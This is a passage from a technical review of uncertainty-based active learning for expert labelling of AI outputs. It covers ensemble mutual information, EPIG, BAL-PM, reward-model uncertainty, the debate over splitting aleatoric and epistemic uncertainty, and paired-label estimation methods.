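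The joint entropy still takes a lot of computation, because it sums over every combination of labels. Ten comparisons with two possible verdicts have 1,024 combinations, while ten images of digits have 10 billion. Kirsch and colleagues calculated the entropy exactly for roughly the first four items in a batch and estimated it from 10,000 random combinations after that. For larger batches, Rubashevskii, Kotova and Panov (2023), in *Scalable Batch Acquisition for Deep Bayesian Active Learning*, propose an approximation that takes less computation.

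Kirsch and colleagues tested their method, BatchBALD, on MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. In one version they included every training image three times with a little random noise, and asked for labels in batches of ten. Taking the items with the highest individual scores did worse than choosing at random, while BatchBALD still did well. On the ordinary collection, BatchBALD needed a median of 90 labels to reach 90% accuracy and 200 to reach 95%, compared with 120 and 250 for selection by individual scores. Pools of AI outputs are probably more like the tripled collection, since a language model often produces near-identical answers to similar prompts.

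BatchBALD can still choose near-duplicates. *Big Batch Bayesian Active Learning by Considering Predictive Probabilities* (Ober, Diethe and colleagues, 2025) gives a small artificial problem in which the batch of two that BatchBALD scores highest is the same point twice. This happens because a noisy verdict leaves much of the model's ignorance in place. For the essay in the table, one label is worth 0.119 bits, and a label for an exact copy adds another 0.100. The copy of the essay adds more than four fifths of what the original gave, whereas the copy of proof step A added less than a quarter.

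Ober and colleagues describe this as a confusion of epistemic and aleatoric uncertainty. Another reading is that the calculation is correct and a noisy item needs several labels. Either way, a developer who has a mathematician for one afternoon probably doesn't want a batch full of near-copies. Ober and colleagues instead choose batches of items whose predicted probabilities vary most across the members, and in different ways from item to item, leaving out the randomness of the label itself. On CIFAR-10, the collection of small photographs, this method was more accurate than BatchBALD and much faster for large batches, though they tested only one small network.

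### Learning about the predictions that matter

A label can give a lot of information about a model's parameters without improving any prediction the developer cares about. Large pools contain strange items, such as garbled text or questions in a field no customer asks about. An ensemble will disagree about many of them because they are unlike its training data, so they rank near the top by mutual information. In *Prediction-Oriented Bayesian Active Learning*, Bickford Smith, Kirsch and colleagues (2023) prove that the gap between information about the model and information about the predictions of interest can be unlimited. In their example, a model must predict values between 0 and 1, but the developer collects measurements further and further outside that range. The information about the model grows to infinity while the information about the predictions shrinks to zero.

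They propose the expected predictive information gain, or EPIG. The developer supplies a sample of target inputs $x_*$, which represent the cases where the model will have to perform. EPIG is the average information that the label of a candidate gives about the label $y_*$ of a target:

$$\text{EPIG}(x) = \mathbb{E}_{x_*}\big[I(y; y_* \mid x, x_*)\big]$$

Suppose that proof step A comes from research-level topology and that the assistant will mostly help with school geometry. The mutual-information score for A is 0.714 whatever the assistant is for. EPIG depends on how the ensemble's predictions for geometry are related to its predictions for A:

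| Predictions for the geometry step | Information from labelling A |
|---|---|
| All four members agree | 0 |
| Members divide as they do over A | 0.547 |
| Members divide as they do over C | 0 |

A label for A shifts confidence from one pair of members to the other, and this affects the geometry prediction only if the same pairs disagree there too. If they do so on 40% of the target steps and all members agree on the rest, the EPIG of A is about 0.22. The ensemble's existing predictions are enough to calculate this without retraining. The computation for scoring grows with the number of targets, so 100 target outputs require roughly 100 times as much, although the members' predictions have to be computed only once.

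In one test by Bickford Smith and colleagues, with a pool of 100,000 artificial points and a budget of 50 labels, selection by mutual information did far worse than random selection. It got worse as the pool grew, because a larger pool contains more extreme points. EPIG did well. They also built a version of MNIST in which the task was to tell 1s from 7s but the pool contained all ten digits. EPIG's advantage was largest there and smaller when the pool matched the task. On three datasets, one each of telescope readings, satellite images and speech recordings, EPIG sometimes only matched mutual information.

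The target sample doesn't need to be very good. EPIG kept most of its advantage on the MNIST tests when the researchers drew the targets from the unlabelled pool itself. The targets can also be inputs that no one has permission to label. For example, a hospital could use confidential patient questions as targets and ask physicians to judge only answers to public ones. An average over typical requests gives little weight to rare ones with serious consequences, so a developer doing safety work would have to include more of those in the sample.

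### Tests on a pool with ambiguous items

Most of these tests used pools with almost no ambiguous items. An early experiment that did include them used Dirty-MNIST, which mixes ordinary handwritten digits with artificial ones that could be either of two digits. *Resource-Efficient and Robust Inference of Deep and Bayesian Neural Networks* (2025) describes how the ambiguous digits are made. A neural network called a variational autoencoder compresses each image into a short list of numbers and can rebuild an image from such a list. Blending the lists for a 4 and a 9, for instance, and rebuilding an image from the blend gives a shape that people could reasonably read as either digit.

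In *Deep Deterministic Uncertainty*, Mukhoti, Kirsch and colleagues (2021) used this mixture as a pool for active learning. They compared three ways of selecting images: the entropy of a single network, the mutual-information score of an ensemble of three networks, and their own method, which selects images whose internal representations lie far from those of the training images. On ordinary MNIST and CIFAR-10, their method clearly beat single-network entropy and roughly matched the ensemble. With ambiguous digits in the pool, the gap between their method and entropy became much wider, and the ensemble's mutual-information score also did much better than the methods that mix the two kinds of uncertainty. The difference grew with the size of the training set.

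One would expect that growth if ambiguous items were taking up the budget. Early on, a network is uncertain about many clean digits, so selection by entropy finds useful ones along with the ambiguous ones. After more training the clean digits are easy, but a shape halfway between a 4 and a 9 still has an entropy of nearly 1 bit, so such shapes fill a larger share of each batch. The experiment supports the case for the score, but its ambiguous items were easy to isolate because the researchers had made them by a single recipe and the rest of the pool was clean. AI outputs are often partly ambiguous and partly unfamiliar, and an ensemble of language-model heads falls much further short of covering all plausible models than three small networks trained on digits do.

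### Saving labels on human preferences

Gleave and Irving made the first attempt to use the score for language-model preferences. They fine-tuned an ensemble of full models and found that selection by mutual information was no better than random choice. Melo, Tigas and colleagues (2024), in *Deep Bayesian Active Learning for Preference Modeling in Large Language Models*, attribute this result to poor uncertainty estimates and redundant batches. Preference data make both problems worse, since annotators agree only 60% to 75% of the time and the cost of retraining forces developers to use large batches.

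Their method, BAL-PM, adds a term for diversity to the mutual-information score:

$$\text{score}(x, y_1, y_2) + \beta \left(\log D(x) - \frac{1}{d}\,\psi\big(n(x) + 1\big)\right)$$

Here $x$ is the prompt, and $y_1$ and $y_2$ are the two responses. $D(x)$ measures the distance from the prompt to its near neighbours in the language model's $d$-dimensional embedding space, so a prompt in a sparse region gets a bonus. $n(x)$ counts the prompts already chosen within that neighbourhood, and $\psi$ is the digamma function, which behaves much like a logarithm. The bonus for a prompt falls each time the batch gains one of its neighbours. $\beta$ sets the balance between the two terms. Only the count changes as the batch fills up, so the method takes much less computation than recalculating a joint score.

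Melo and colleagues ran the language model once to compute embeddings for the whole pool, then trained an ensemble of small adapter networks on them. They tested the method on two existing sets of human preferences about summaries, one for Reddit posts and one for CNN and *Daily Mail* articles. It needed 33% fewer labels than random selection on the Reddit set and 68% fewer on the news set to learn an equally good preference model.

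These savings are large, but they measure how well a model predicts annotators' choices between summaries, which doesn't show that an assistant improves. *Random Is Hard to Beat*, which trained a language model directly on the preferences it selected, found much less benefit from using uncertainty. Part of BAL-PM's benefit may also come from its diversity term, which depends only on the prompts and would work the same way if every label were random.

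### How well reward models estimate their own ignorance

A score based on an ensemble depends on the quality of the ensemble, which *RewardUQ* tests separately. Its four methods predict a reward and an interval around it for each response. A prediction counts as confident if the intervals of the two responses don't overlap. The main measure increases with confident correct predictions and decreases with confident wrong ones. *RewardUQ* trained each method on up to three preference collections of 62,000 to 273,000 pairs and tested all of them on RewardBench, a standard benchmark for reward models. The underlying language models had between 0.6 billion and 32 billion parameters, although the two most computationally demanding methods went only up to 4 billion.

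The single linear head came first in most settings but did worse than the ensemble of heads on one of the collections. The choice of starting model mattered more than the choice of method. Methods that freeze the language model did much better when that model had already been trained as a reward model, here on about 26 million preference pairs. When they started from a general-purpose model, they did worse than the adapters and dropout, which also adjust the language model itself. Most earlier work, including the tests of BAL-PM, started from general-purpose models, so it may have underestimated how well uncertainty-based selection can work.

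This suits expert review because small heads on a frozen model take little compute to retrain after every batch of labels. A developer who starts from a good reward model may not need anything more elaborate. Larger models brought diminishing returns, which the paper attributes to overconfidence. As models grew, the rate of confident mistakes fell more slowly than the rate of confident correct predictions rose. Calibration was reasonable, with an average gap between predicted and actual win rates that was usually below 10 percentage points. For example, among pairs where a method predicts a 70% chance that one response wins, that response should win about 70% of the time.

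*RewardUQ* did not test whether any of these methods saves labels. Like the image benchmarks, RewardBench also records only one verdict per pair, so good results on it don't show that an ensemble's disagreement identifies the outputs where the model could learn from an expert.

### Ratings with several valid answers

The score so far applies to labels from a short list, such as approve or reject. Reviewers often give numbers instead, and then many developers measure ignorance by how much the members' average predictions differ. This fails when a question has several valid answers. Suppose physicians rate an answer from 0 to 100. One member of an ensemble predicts a broad spread of ratings around 50, with a standard deviation of about 20. Another predicts two groups of ratings, one near 30 and one near 70. The two predictions have the same average and about the same variance, so a measure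 based on averages is zero. Yet the members disagree about whether the physicians form two groups, which a few more ratings would show.

Mutual information captures this because it depends on the whole shape of each prediction. But when a prediction is a mixture of several bell curves, its entropy has no exact formula. Guilhoto, Kaushal and Perdikaris (2026), in *A Mutual Information Lower Bound for Multimodal Regression Active Learning*, therefore use known bounds, subtracting an upper bound on the members' average entropy from a lower bound on the entropy of the combined prediction. The result never exceeds the true mutual information, so the ensemble's members do disagree about an item with a high score. The ranking can still be wrong, because an informative item with a loose bound may rank below a less informative one.

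They tested the method on three simulated problems, each with a pool of 50,000 items and an ensemble of eight. The most revealing one simulates a chain of five particles, each of which can settle in one of two positions. Two members of the ensemble may agree on a particle's average position while one predicts that it stays on the left and the other that it could end up on either side. After 1,100 labels, the loss was 71 with the new score, 122 with selection by the variance of the members' predicted averages, 304 with a method that spreads its choices evenly over the inputs, and 518 with random selection. On the other two problems, spreading choices evenly worked about as well as the new score, because the regions with several valid answers were already visible in the inputs.

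The method requires a model that outputs an explicit predicted distribution, so the method cannot score free text directly. A small network on top of a language model could produce such a distribution for numerical ratings, but Guilhoto and colleagues have so far tested the score only on simulated data.

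## Where the split between the two uncertainties breaks down

The experiments above mostly tested whether the mutual-information score reduces the number of labels needed. Testing whether the score measures model ignorance is harder, because it requires knowing how far each prediction is from the truth, and the truth about an ambiguous question is a distribution over several answers. *The Illusion of Certainty* (Tomov, Fuchsgruber et al., 2026) estimated such distributions for about 3,000 questions. The score ranked language models' errors well on questions with one right answer but did little better than guessing on questions with several.

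The method measures ignorance as the Kullback-Leibler divergence from the true distribution of answers to the model's, the part of the training loss that learning can remove. To estimate the model's distribution, it samples 30 answers and uses a second model to group those with the same meaning, so that "Paris" and "The capital is Paris" count as one answer. A model has zero ignorance about a question if it gives every valid answer its true probability.

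### Questions with one right answer

When only one answer is right, the divergence is $-\log_2 p(\text{right answer})$, and entropy tracks it closely. A spread-out prediction must be poor because it can't give any answer much probability. If a prediction over two options has an entropy of at least 0.9 bits, neither option has more than about 68%, so the divergence is at least 0.55 bits.

A concentrated prediction is usually good, but not always. A model that puts 95% on one of two answers has a loss of 0.07 bits if that answer is right and 4.3 bits if it is wrong. A model with a low average loss therefore can't make many such mistakes. If the average loss is 0.5 bits and half the predictions are this confident, at most 23% of the confident ones are wrong.

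The mutual-information score cannot exceed the entropy of the average prediction, so a high score also means the average is spread out. If the members are accurate, each member's entropy is close to zero, and the score nearly equals the entropy of the average. Questions with one answer have no ambiguity, so an ensemble's success on them doesn't show that the score separates model ignorance from ambiguity.

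### Questions with several right answers

A spread-out prediction can be exactly right if several answers are valid. Tomov and colleagues prove that no number calculated from a model's prediction can then distinguish ignorance from ambiguity, a result they call non-identifiability. For any prediction $p$ over $K$ answers, the true distribution might be $p$ itself, in which case the model's ignorance is zero. Or the only right answer might be the one the model considers least likely. That answer has a probability of at most $1/K$, so the divergence is at least $\log_2 K$. The prediction is the same in both cases, so its entropy and anything else calculated from it are also the same.

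This is a worst-case result. Even when a question has one answer, a confident prediction may be right or badly wrong, and nothing computed from the prediction shows which. Ambiguity removes the statistical link that made entropy useful on average. Tomov and colleagues add that the problem arises because the developer does not know how ambiguous each question is. If a developer knew that answers to a certain kind of question were always evenly split, a concentrated prediction would be the sign of ignorance, and sending the lowest-entropy predictions to experts first would work. So a developer who puts proofs in one queue and poems in another may recover part of the link within each queue.

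### The test on ambiguous questions

Tomov and colleagues took two existing collections of questions that have several answers, MAQA and AmbigQA, and rephrased each question to request a single answer, such as "What is one essential component of the fire triangle?" They searched English Wikipedia for passages that mention both the question's main keyword and a candidate answer, and used a language model to check that each passage states the fact. For the fire triangle question, they found 31 passages for heat, 32 for fuel and 25 for oxygen, so each answer's "true" share is about a third. The new datasets, MAQA\* and AmbigQA\*, have 468 and 2,553 questions. Answers are more spread out in MAQA\*, with an average entropy of 1.6 bits, than in AmbigQA\*, with 0.9.

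The ensemble was Llama 3.1, Gemma 3 and Qwen 2.5, three language models with 8 to 14 billion parameters. Tomov and colleagues tested both the base and instruction-tuned versions. Each figure below is the probability that, of two questions, the one with the higher score also has the larger divergence. As with AUROC, 0.5 is what guessing would give. TriviaQA is a standard set of questions with one answer each.

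| Method | TriviaQA | MAQA\* | AmbigQA\* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mutual information of the ensemble | 0.85–0.87 | 0.50–0.51 | 0.58–0.60 |
| Entropy of one model's grouped answers | 0.73–0.91 | 0.52–0.59 | 0.57–0.67 |
| Small network reading one model's internal activations | 0.69–0.80 | 0.56–0.64 | 0.61–0.62 |

Mutual information was the weakest of the three on MAQA\*, although it is designed to exclude ambiguity. The small network did only somewhat better, even though Tomov and colleagues trained it to predict the divergence itself, which also excludes ambiguity. When they sorted questions by ambiguity, the scores became less accurate as ambiguity rose, and many ranked errors in the wrong direction for the most ambiguous questions.

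Entropy also worked less well for larger models. On MAQA\* it scored 0.69 for a Gemma model with 1 billion parameters and 0.52 for one with 27 billion. The small model often hasn't learned any of the answers, so its spread-out predictions do indicate ignorance. The large model has learned more of the true spread of answers. A reward model could change in the same way as it trains on more labels, which would make its uncertainty a poorer guide to its ignorance.

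### Is a label wasted when every member is wrong?

The formal argument against ensembles is a counterexample in which three members answer the fire-triangle question, each certain of a different component. They disagree as much as three members can, so the score is at its maximum, 1.58 bits. But their average gives each answer a probability of one third, which matches the true distribution, so Tomov and colleagues count this ensemble as having no ignorance.

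The average is right, but none of the members is. Different predictions for the same question can't all match the true distribution, so a positive score always means that at least one member is wrong. Whether a label corrects that member depends on how the developer uses it. Suppose each of three members gives a different answer 98% and the other two 1% each, and an annotator answers "heat". If the developer uses Bayes' rule to reweight the members, the one that favours heat gets 98% of the weight. The average probability of heat rises from 33% to 96%, and the average prediction, which had matched the true distribution exactly, is now 2.2 bits off. More labels don't fix this, because reweighting only shifts weight among members that are all wrong.

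Retraining the members works better. After enough labels of "heat", "fuel" and "oxygen", all three members should move towards spreading their probability evenly across the three answers. The score then falls towards zero and the question leaves the queue, whereas ranking by entropy would keep it at the top. The labels therefore help, although a single label can make the prediction worse.

The same can happen in expert review. Suppose a poem truly divides poets, and four reward models predict 95%, 95%, 5% and 5% approval because they learned from different verdicts. The poem scores 0.714 bits, the same as proof step A with those predictions. In both cases the expected loss on the next verdict starts at 1 bit. It falls to 0.14 if a mathematician calls the proof step invalid and the developer reweights the models, but rises to 1.77 if the developer reweights them after a poet calls the poem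 good. Repeated labels on the same output would distinguish the two cases.

Ensemble members trained on the same labels should rarely disagree in this way about a type of output with many labels, because they have all seen the same split in those labels. The risk is greatest early on, when each type has only a few labels. In the experiment that mixed ambiguous digits into MNIST, the three networks shared a training set, and their mutual-information score discounted the ambiguous digits.

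### Whether the benchmark is a fair test

The three language models in the test are a poor substitute for such an ensemble. The derivation of the score assumes that members are plausible settings of one model, given the same data. Llama, Gemma and Qwen were trained on different text and tuned differently by different companies, so they may disagree for reasons unrelated to what any shared set of labels leaves uncertain. Three members are also very few. The same three models did very well on TriviaQA, though, so their disagreement is informative when only one answer is right. The test shows that disagreement between separately built language models is a bad measure of ignorance about ambiguous questions, but it is much weaker evidence about twenty small heads trained on one set of expert labels.

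Using Wikipedia counts as the truth is harder to defend. Tomov and colleagues argue that a model trained on ever more text should approach the frequencies in that text, so the target should be based on those frequencies. They acknowledge that nobody has shown that language models do this. Counts from two other large text collections gave similar distributions and results, which shows that the counts are stable but not that they are the right target.

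A model that always answers "heat" when asked for one component of the fire triangle is always correct, so it hasn't failed a user who wants only one. But Tomov and colleagues assign a probability of 0.01 to valid answers that never appear in the samples, so this model's ignorance comes to about 2.7 bits, the same as for a model that gives the right answer to a single-answer question only 15% of the time. Many instruction-tuned models in the test repeated one answer in this way even when several were valid.

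Their example of a question with several answers is which medication to take for type 2 diabetes. Wikipedia shows how often people write about each drug, whereas an expert reviewer would judge which drugs suit a patient. The divergence is the right kind of measure for a reward model, which does need to match a distribution, but that distribution should come from the verdicts of qualified judges. Noisy or irrelevant targets would pull every method's score towards 0.5, but they can't explain the whole result, since entropy still scored 0.69 for the smallest Gemma model.

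### Conflict and ignorance

A separate criticism applies even when the questions aren't ambiguous. *Quantifying Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (Wimmer, Sale and colleagues, 2022) lists properties that a measure of ignorance should have and shows that mutual information lacks some of them.

A measure of model ignorance should naturally be highest when the model has no information. For an output that a judge will approve or reject, one way to represent total ignorance is to treat every approval probability from 0 to 1 as equally plausible. Mutual information is then only 0.28 bits. It reaches its maximum of 1 bit when the model treats certain approval and certain rejection as equally likely and rules out every probability in between, which requires a lot of information. Wimmer and colleagues conclude that mutual information measures conflict between hypotheses more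 than ignorance.

This behaviour makes sense for choosing the next label, because one verdict settles which of two certain and opposite hypotheses is right but barely narrows down a completely unknown probability. However, it means that an output of an entirely new type can rank below one on which the members confidently disagree, even if labelling a dozen outputs of the new type would be worthwhile.

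The score should also depend on how far apart the plausible probabilities are, not on where they lie. But two members at 40% and 60% score 0.029 bits, while two at 79% and 99% score 0.089, three times as much for the same 20-point gap. A developer who cares only about the verdict would want the opposite ranking, because the first pair predicts different verdicts while both members of the second pair predict approval.

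Wimmer and colleagues also claim that the score can fail to rise when the plausible probabilities spread out around the same average. This appears to be a mistake, because entropy is concave. Spreading the probabilities out without changing their average always lowers the members' average entropy and raises the score. The paper's example changes the average as well as the spread.

The most important problem for expert review is that the other half of the split, the members' average entropy, can be high because of ignorance, though developers often use it to measure ambiguity. Under total ignorance it is 0.72 bits, although the true ambiguity could be anything from 0 to 1. A developer who discarded outputs with a high average entropy as "ambiguous" would therefore lose some that the model knows nothing about. Wimmer and colleagues saw signs of this in practice. They trained ensembles of ten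 networks on growing shares of CIFAR-10, and the estimate of aleatoric uncertainty, which should stay constant or rise towards its true value, started high and fell. In another test they shrank images of digits to 3 by 3 pixels. Accuracy collapsed, but the ensemble's estimate of epistemic uncertainty stayed low.

Some researchers measure ignorance by the variance of the members' predicted probabilities instead. *Label-wise Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty Quantification* (2024) discusses the objections to entropy. Because of these objections, Grünefeld, Frellsen and Hardmeier (2026) use the variance for each label separately in *An Isotropic Approach to Efficient Uncertainty Quantification with Gradient Norms*. The variance is 0.01 for both pairs above. However, it still ranks conflict above ignorance, with 0.25 for the two certain and opposite hypotheses and 0.083 for total ignorance.

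### The dispute over the dichotomy

Kirchhof, Kasneci and Kasneci (2025) question whether uncertainty divides into two kinds at all. They argue that popular definitions of aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty contradict each other and stop making sense once a chatbot can talk with its user. They propose instead studying what users leave out of their requests, how a model can ask follow-up questions, and how it can express uncertainty in words rather than one or two numbers.

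A coin toss seems random, but someone who knew the coin's exact physical state could predict it better than chance. *Extending Epistemic Uncertainty Beyond Parameters Would Assist in Designing Reliable LLMs* (2025) uses this example to argue that the distinction is clear only within a chosen model of the situation. *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind* (2026) proves that some uncertainty fits neither category as people usually define them. It isn't due to chance, and no amount of the usual data removes it, but a single observation of another kind does. The request to act as a PostgreSQL server is like this, since a thousand more annotators could not resolve the uncertainty but one sentence from the user would.

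*Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* (Bickford Smith, Kossen and colleagues, 2024) offers the most developed alternative. It starts from the decision someone has to make and the loss from getting it wrong. It defines uncertainty as the loss the decision-maker expects after choosing the best action, and the reducible part as the amount that loss is expected to fall with more data. The reducible part depends on the loss function, the learning method and the rule for collecting data, so it is not a property of the prediction alone.

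Their analysis also helps explain why mutual information can work in active learning and fail in a test like that of Tomov and colleagues. In simple simulations, mutual information was a poor estimate of how much predictive entropy would eventually fall with unlimited data, but a better estimate of how much the next label would reveal about the model's parameters. In some active-learning experiments, plain entropy estimated the eventual fall better, yet selecting examples by mutual information produced more accurate models. Active learning adds a few labels at a time, so what the next label reveals matters more than the eventual fall. Tomov and colleagues measured a third quantity, how wrong a model currently is.

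*Subjective Risk Decomposition* (Alamri, Caprio and Brown, 2026) reports that Sale and colleagues defended the distinction in 2026, arguing that it is sound and that the problem lies in the current mathematics. *JUCAL* also supports keeping the distinction, since someone who knew the exact probability of every label would have no epistemic uncertainty left, even if several labels remained possible.

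Alamri and colleagues try to explain the competing measures instead of choosing one. They show that the usual pair of measures follows from one loss function, and that a different loss gives a different pair. Their decomposition also has a third term, the distance between the ensemble's average prediction and the truth, which nobody can calculate from the ensemble alone. It captures the case where every member is confidently wrong, which the mutual-information score misses. If all the members give a proof step a 95% chance of approval and only 1% of mathematicians would approve it, the third term is about 6 bits.

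For expert review, much of this dispute is about words, because both sides can accept that whether uncertainty can be reduced depends on who gives the label and what that person knows. The distinction still helps decide where to send an output, but the evidence doesn't support basing that decision on a single number.

### Checks before trusting the score

A developer can test the score on their own outputs with a small part of the expert budget. One test uses outputs with known status, for example 50 with errors that experts agree on and 50 that divide experts, chosen so that the ensemble's average prediction is near 50% in both groups. Entropy then can't separate the groups, so any separation comes from disagreement between ensemble members. With 50 outputs in each group, an AUROC of 0.60 could easily be luck, but 0.70 almost certainly isn't.

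The developer can also test the split without more expert time by training the ensemble on 10%, 30% and then all of the existing labels, and measuring both uncertainties on the same outputs each time. The mutual-information score should fall for types of output that gain many labels, while the members' average entropy should stay about the same. If the average entropy also falls, as it did in the CIFAR-10 experiment, part of the apparent ambiguity was ignorance, and the developer shouldn't use average entropy to discard outputs.

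It also helps to train a second ensemble from different random seeds and compare the 100 outputs that each ensemble ranks highest. This takes little compute if the members are small heads on a frozen language model. If the two lists share few outputs, the ranking reflects the seeds more than the data. Outputs from a field missing from the training data should also score higher on model ignorance than familiar ones. If they don't, the members are probably too similar to reveal what the model hasn't learned.

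None of these tests shows that the selected labels improve the model. To find out, the developer has to compare models trained on batches chosen by the score, by entropy and at random, using expert judgments held out of training. The results may not carry over from one kind of output to another. Grünefeld and colleagues estimated uncertainty from how much a language model's answer would change if its parameters changed. Their combined estimate of both uncertainties predicted correct answers with an AUROC of 0.63 on TruthfulQA, where questions have conflicting plausible answers, but was near chance on TriviaQA. The ensemble of Tomov and colleagues did best on TriviaQA and failed on ambiguous questions. A developer who reviews both proofs and poems should therefore test the score on each separately.

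## Measuring the split with two labels per item

The scores described so far estimate ignorance from model predictions alone, and Tomov and colleagues proved that no such estimate is reliable when nobody knows how ambiguous each question is. A second expert's verdict on the same output supplies part of the missing information. Suppose a model predicts a 50% chance of approval for every output in a batch. If two experts judging the same output nearly always agree, the model hasn't learned something the experts know. If they agree only half the time, the outputs are ambiguous.

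### Why one label is not enough

Suppose the model predicts a 50% chance of approval for each of 100 poems and 100 proof steps. Judges are evenly split on each poem. Half of the proof steps are valid, and any mathematician can tell which, but the model can't. With one label per output, the developer gets about 50 approvals and 50 rejections from each pool. Labelling a million more outputs this way would not distinguish the two pools, because each would still get about half approvals.

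The pools look different as soon as two judges, working separately, label each output:

| Two verdicts | Poems | Proof steps |
|---|---|---|
| Both approve | 25 | 50 |
| One approves and one rejects | 50 | 0 |
| Both reject | 25 | 50 |

*Provable Uncertainty Decomposition via Higher-Order Calibration* (Ahdritz, Gollakota and colleagues, 2024) makes the same argument with X-rays. When a model predicts a 50% chance that a bone needs a cast, a second doctor's opinion on each scan shows whether the scans are ambiguous or the model can't tell the clear cases apart.

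The agreement rate also gives the size of each part. Let $p$ be the share of qualified judges who would approve a given output. Two judges picked at random both approve it with probability $p^2$ and both reject it with probability $(1-p)^2$, so they agree with probability $1 - 2p(1-p)$. Averaged over a group of outputs,

$$\text{agreement rate} = 1 - 2\,\mathbb{E}[p(1-p)]$$

If an approval counts as 1 and a rejection as 0, the variance of a single verdict splits into two parts:

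$$m(1-m) = \mathbb{E}[p(1-p)] + \mathrm{Var}(p)$$

Here $m$ is the group's average approval rate. The first part is ambiguity, the disagreement that remains within each output. The second is ignorance, which measures how much the true approval rates differ among outputs that receive the same prediction from the model.

Suppose judges agree on 80% of the outputs in a group where the model correctly predicts an average approval rate of 50%. Then $0.80 = 1 - 2\,\mathbb{E}[p(1-p)]$, so the ambiguity part is 0.10. The total variance is $0.5 \times 0.5 = 0.25$, which leaves 0.15 for ignorance. In a group with a 70% approval rate, the total variance is $0.7 \times 0.3 = 0.21$, so the same agreement rate would leave 0.11 for ignorance.

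Ignorance is therefore 60% of the variance in the first group, and Cohen's kappa for the two judges is also 0.6. The two figures always match in a group of outputs that the model treats alike, provided the judges are random draws from the same population. High kappa in such a group is a good reason to buy expert labels, since the experts can tell apart outputs that the model can't. Kappa for a whole dataset can't be interpreted this way, because it partly reflects differences between outputs that the model already predicts well.

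### Training a model on pairs of answers

An agreement rate describes a group. Johnson, Tarlow and colleagues (2024), in *Experts Don't Cheat*, build the same idea into training, so that a model can estimate its ignorance about each new input:

1. Collect two independent answers to every training input.
2. Train the model to predict the first answer from the input, and then the second answer from the input and the first answer together.
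3. For a new input $x$, compute the model's probability for some answer $y$.
4. Feed $y$ back in as if a person had given it, and compute the probability that the second answer is also $y$.

The increase from step 3 to step 4 measures ignorance. Johnson and colleagues call the extra look "cheating", by analogy with a student who gains from copying a neighbour's answer only if they don't know it. Their estimate of the variance due to ignorance is

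$$\hat V(y \mid x) = \hat p_1(y \mid x)\,\big[\hat p_2(y \mid y, x) - \hat p_1(y \mid x)\big]$$

where $\hat p_1$ is the prediction for the first answer and $\hat p_2$ the prediction for the second. One poet's approval says nothing about the next poet's verdict, so the prediction for a poem stays at 0.5 and the estimate is zero. One mathematician's approval settles the proof step. The prediction rises to 1 and the estimate is $0.5 \times 0.5 = 0.25$. In the group with 80% agreement, the prediction rises from 0.5 to 0.8, which gives 0.15, the same figure as before.

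The central result, Theorem 3.2, applies when a model's predictions for pairs of answers are calibrated, meaning that each pair occurs as often as predicted among inputs the model treats alike. The model's prediction for a single answer then equals the average true probability across those inputs. Its predicted covariance between the two answers equals the covariance of the true probabilities, which is the measure of ignorance the developer wants. Conversely, every correct set of averages and covariances corresponds to exactly one calibrated predictor of pairs.

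The theorem assumes that the two answers are independent draws from the same distribution for that input, but not that the model is accurate or that the true probabilities follow any particular pattern. A crude model that can't tell poems from proof steps can still correctly estimate how much the outputs it groups together differ. Ensembles don't have this guarantee. In a simulated problem where the true probability fluctuated too fast for the networks to follow, the members of an ensemble converged on the same wrong prediction, and the ensemble's uncertainty estimate was low.

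Calibration is the difficult condition. Training on pairs encourages it, but only a model with enough capacity and data will get close. For yes-or-no labels, Johnson and colleagues therefore offer a check that works even on a badly calibrated model. It needs a held-out set of outputs with two labels each, $y_1$ and $y_2$, and multiplies the two prediction errors:

$$(y_1 - \hat p)(y_2 - \hat p)$$

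Because the judges are independent, this product averages $(p - \hat p)^2$, the squared gap between the prediction and the true value, even though nobody observes $p$. For a prediction of 50%, each agreeing pair contributes 0.25 and each disagreeing pair −0.25, so 80% agreement again gives an average of 0.15.

This product could also test whether an ensemble's mutual-information score detects model ignorance. A developer could double-label some high-scoring and some low-scoring outputs, all with predictions near 50%, and compare the average product in each group. If the averages are about the same, the score is not detecting ignorance.

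### How well the paired estimate worked

Johnson and colleagues tested the method on CIFAR-10H, which contains 10,000 small photographs, each labelled by at least 50 people, enough to approximate the true probabilities well. The comparison models trained on the same labels but treated each photograph's two answers as separate examples. In a harder version of the task, they added categories and scrambled the centre of each picture. The table gives the variance each method attributed to ignorance, followed by the actual squared error of its predictions.

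| Method | Ordinary pictures | Harder pictures |
|---|---|---|
| Ensemble of eight networks | 0.014 / 0.053 | 0.014 / 0.148 |
| One network trained on pairs | 0.052 / 0.068 | 0.134 / 0.154 |
| One network trained on pairs, with a design that lowers certainty on unfamiliar inputs | 0.054 / 0.052 | 0.153 / 0.150 |

The ensemble's error nearly tripled on the harder pictures while its estimate stayed the same. The paired estimates rose with the error. On ordinary pictures, the paired networks were about as accurate as comparable networks trained on single labels. They sometimes overfitted the small dataset and produced negative variances, which are impossible, so the researchers added a penalty to discourage them.

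Free text is harder because most sentences have a low probability even when they are correct. Johnson and colleagues tested the method on free text by training a small language model to make true statements about digits of pi, such as how a digit is spelled or whether it is even. They used the ratio of a statement's probabilities before and after the model saw the first answer, which cancels out the effect of having many possible phrasings. For the 2,506th digit, which the model had not learned, the probability of "That's spelled S E V E N" rose about tenfold after it saw the first answer. Filtering answers by this ratio left about as many false statements as other common filters, or fewer. However, a few malformed sentences had ratios around 10,000 times too large. The task was artificial and the model had only 19 million parameters, so it's uncertain how well the method would work for a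 large language model that drafts medical answers.

Some later methods use repeated labels only to estimate ambiguity. *Enhancing the Reliability of Medical AI through Expert-guided Uncertainty Modeling* (2026) trains one ensemble on ordinary labels to estimate ignorance. It then tunes a second ensemble on soft labels, which record how expert opinion divides, to estimate ambiguity. In *Credal Concept Bottleneck Models for Epistemic-Aleatoric Uncertainty Decomposition* (2026), the correlation score for ambiguity estimates was 0.785 with training on annotators' disagreement and 0.523 without any annotator labels. The ignorance estimates scored only about 0.28 in both cases.

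### What two labels leave open

Two labels per output determine the average amount of ambiguity in a group but not how it is spread across outputs. An 80% agreement rate could come from a group in which 60% of the outputs have a clear answer and judges split evenly over the other 40%, or from one in which every output has a right answer and each judge independently misses it 11% of the time. Further labels are mostly wasted on the contested outputs in the first group, but in the second group a majority vote of three experts would cut the error rate to about 4%.

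A third label doesn't distinguish these groups, because all three judges agree on 70% of outputs in both. A fourth label does, because the judges split two to two on 15% of outputs in the first group and 6% in the second.

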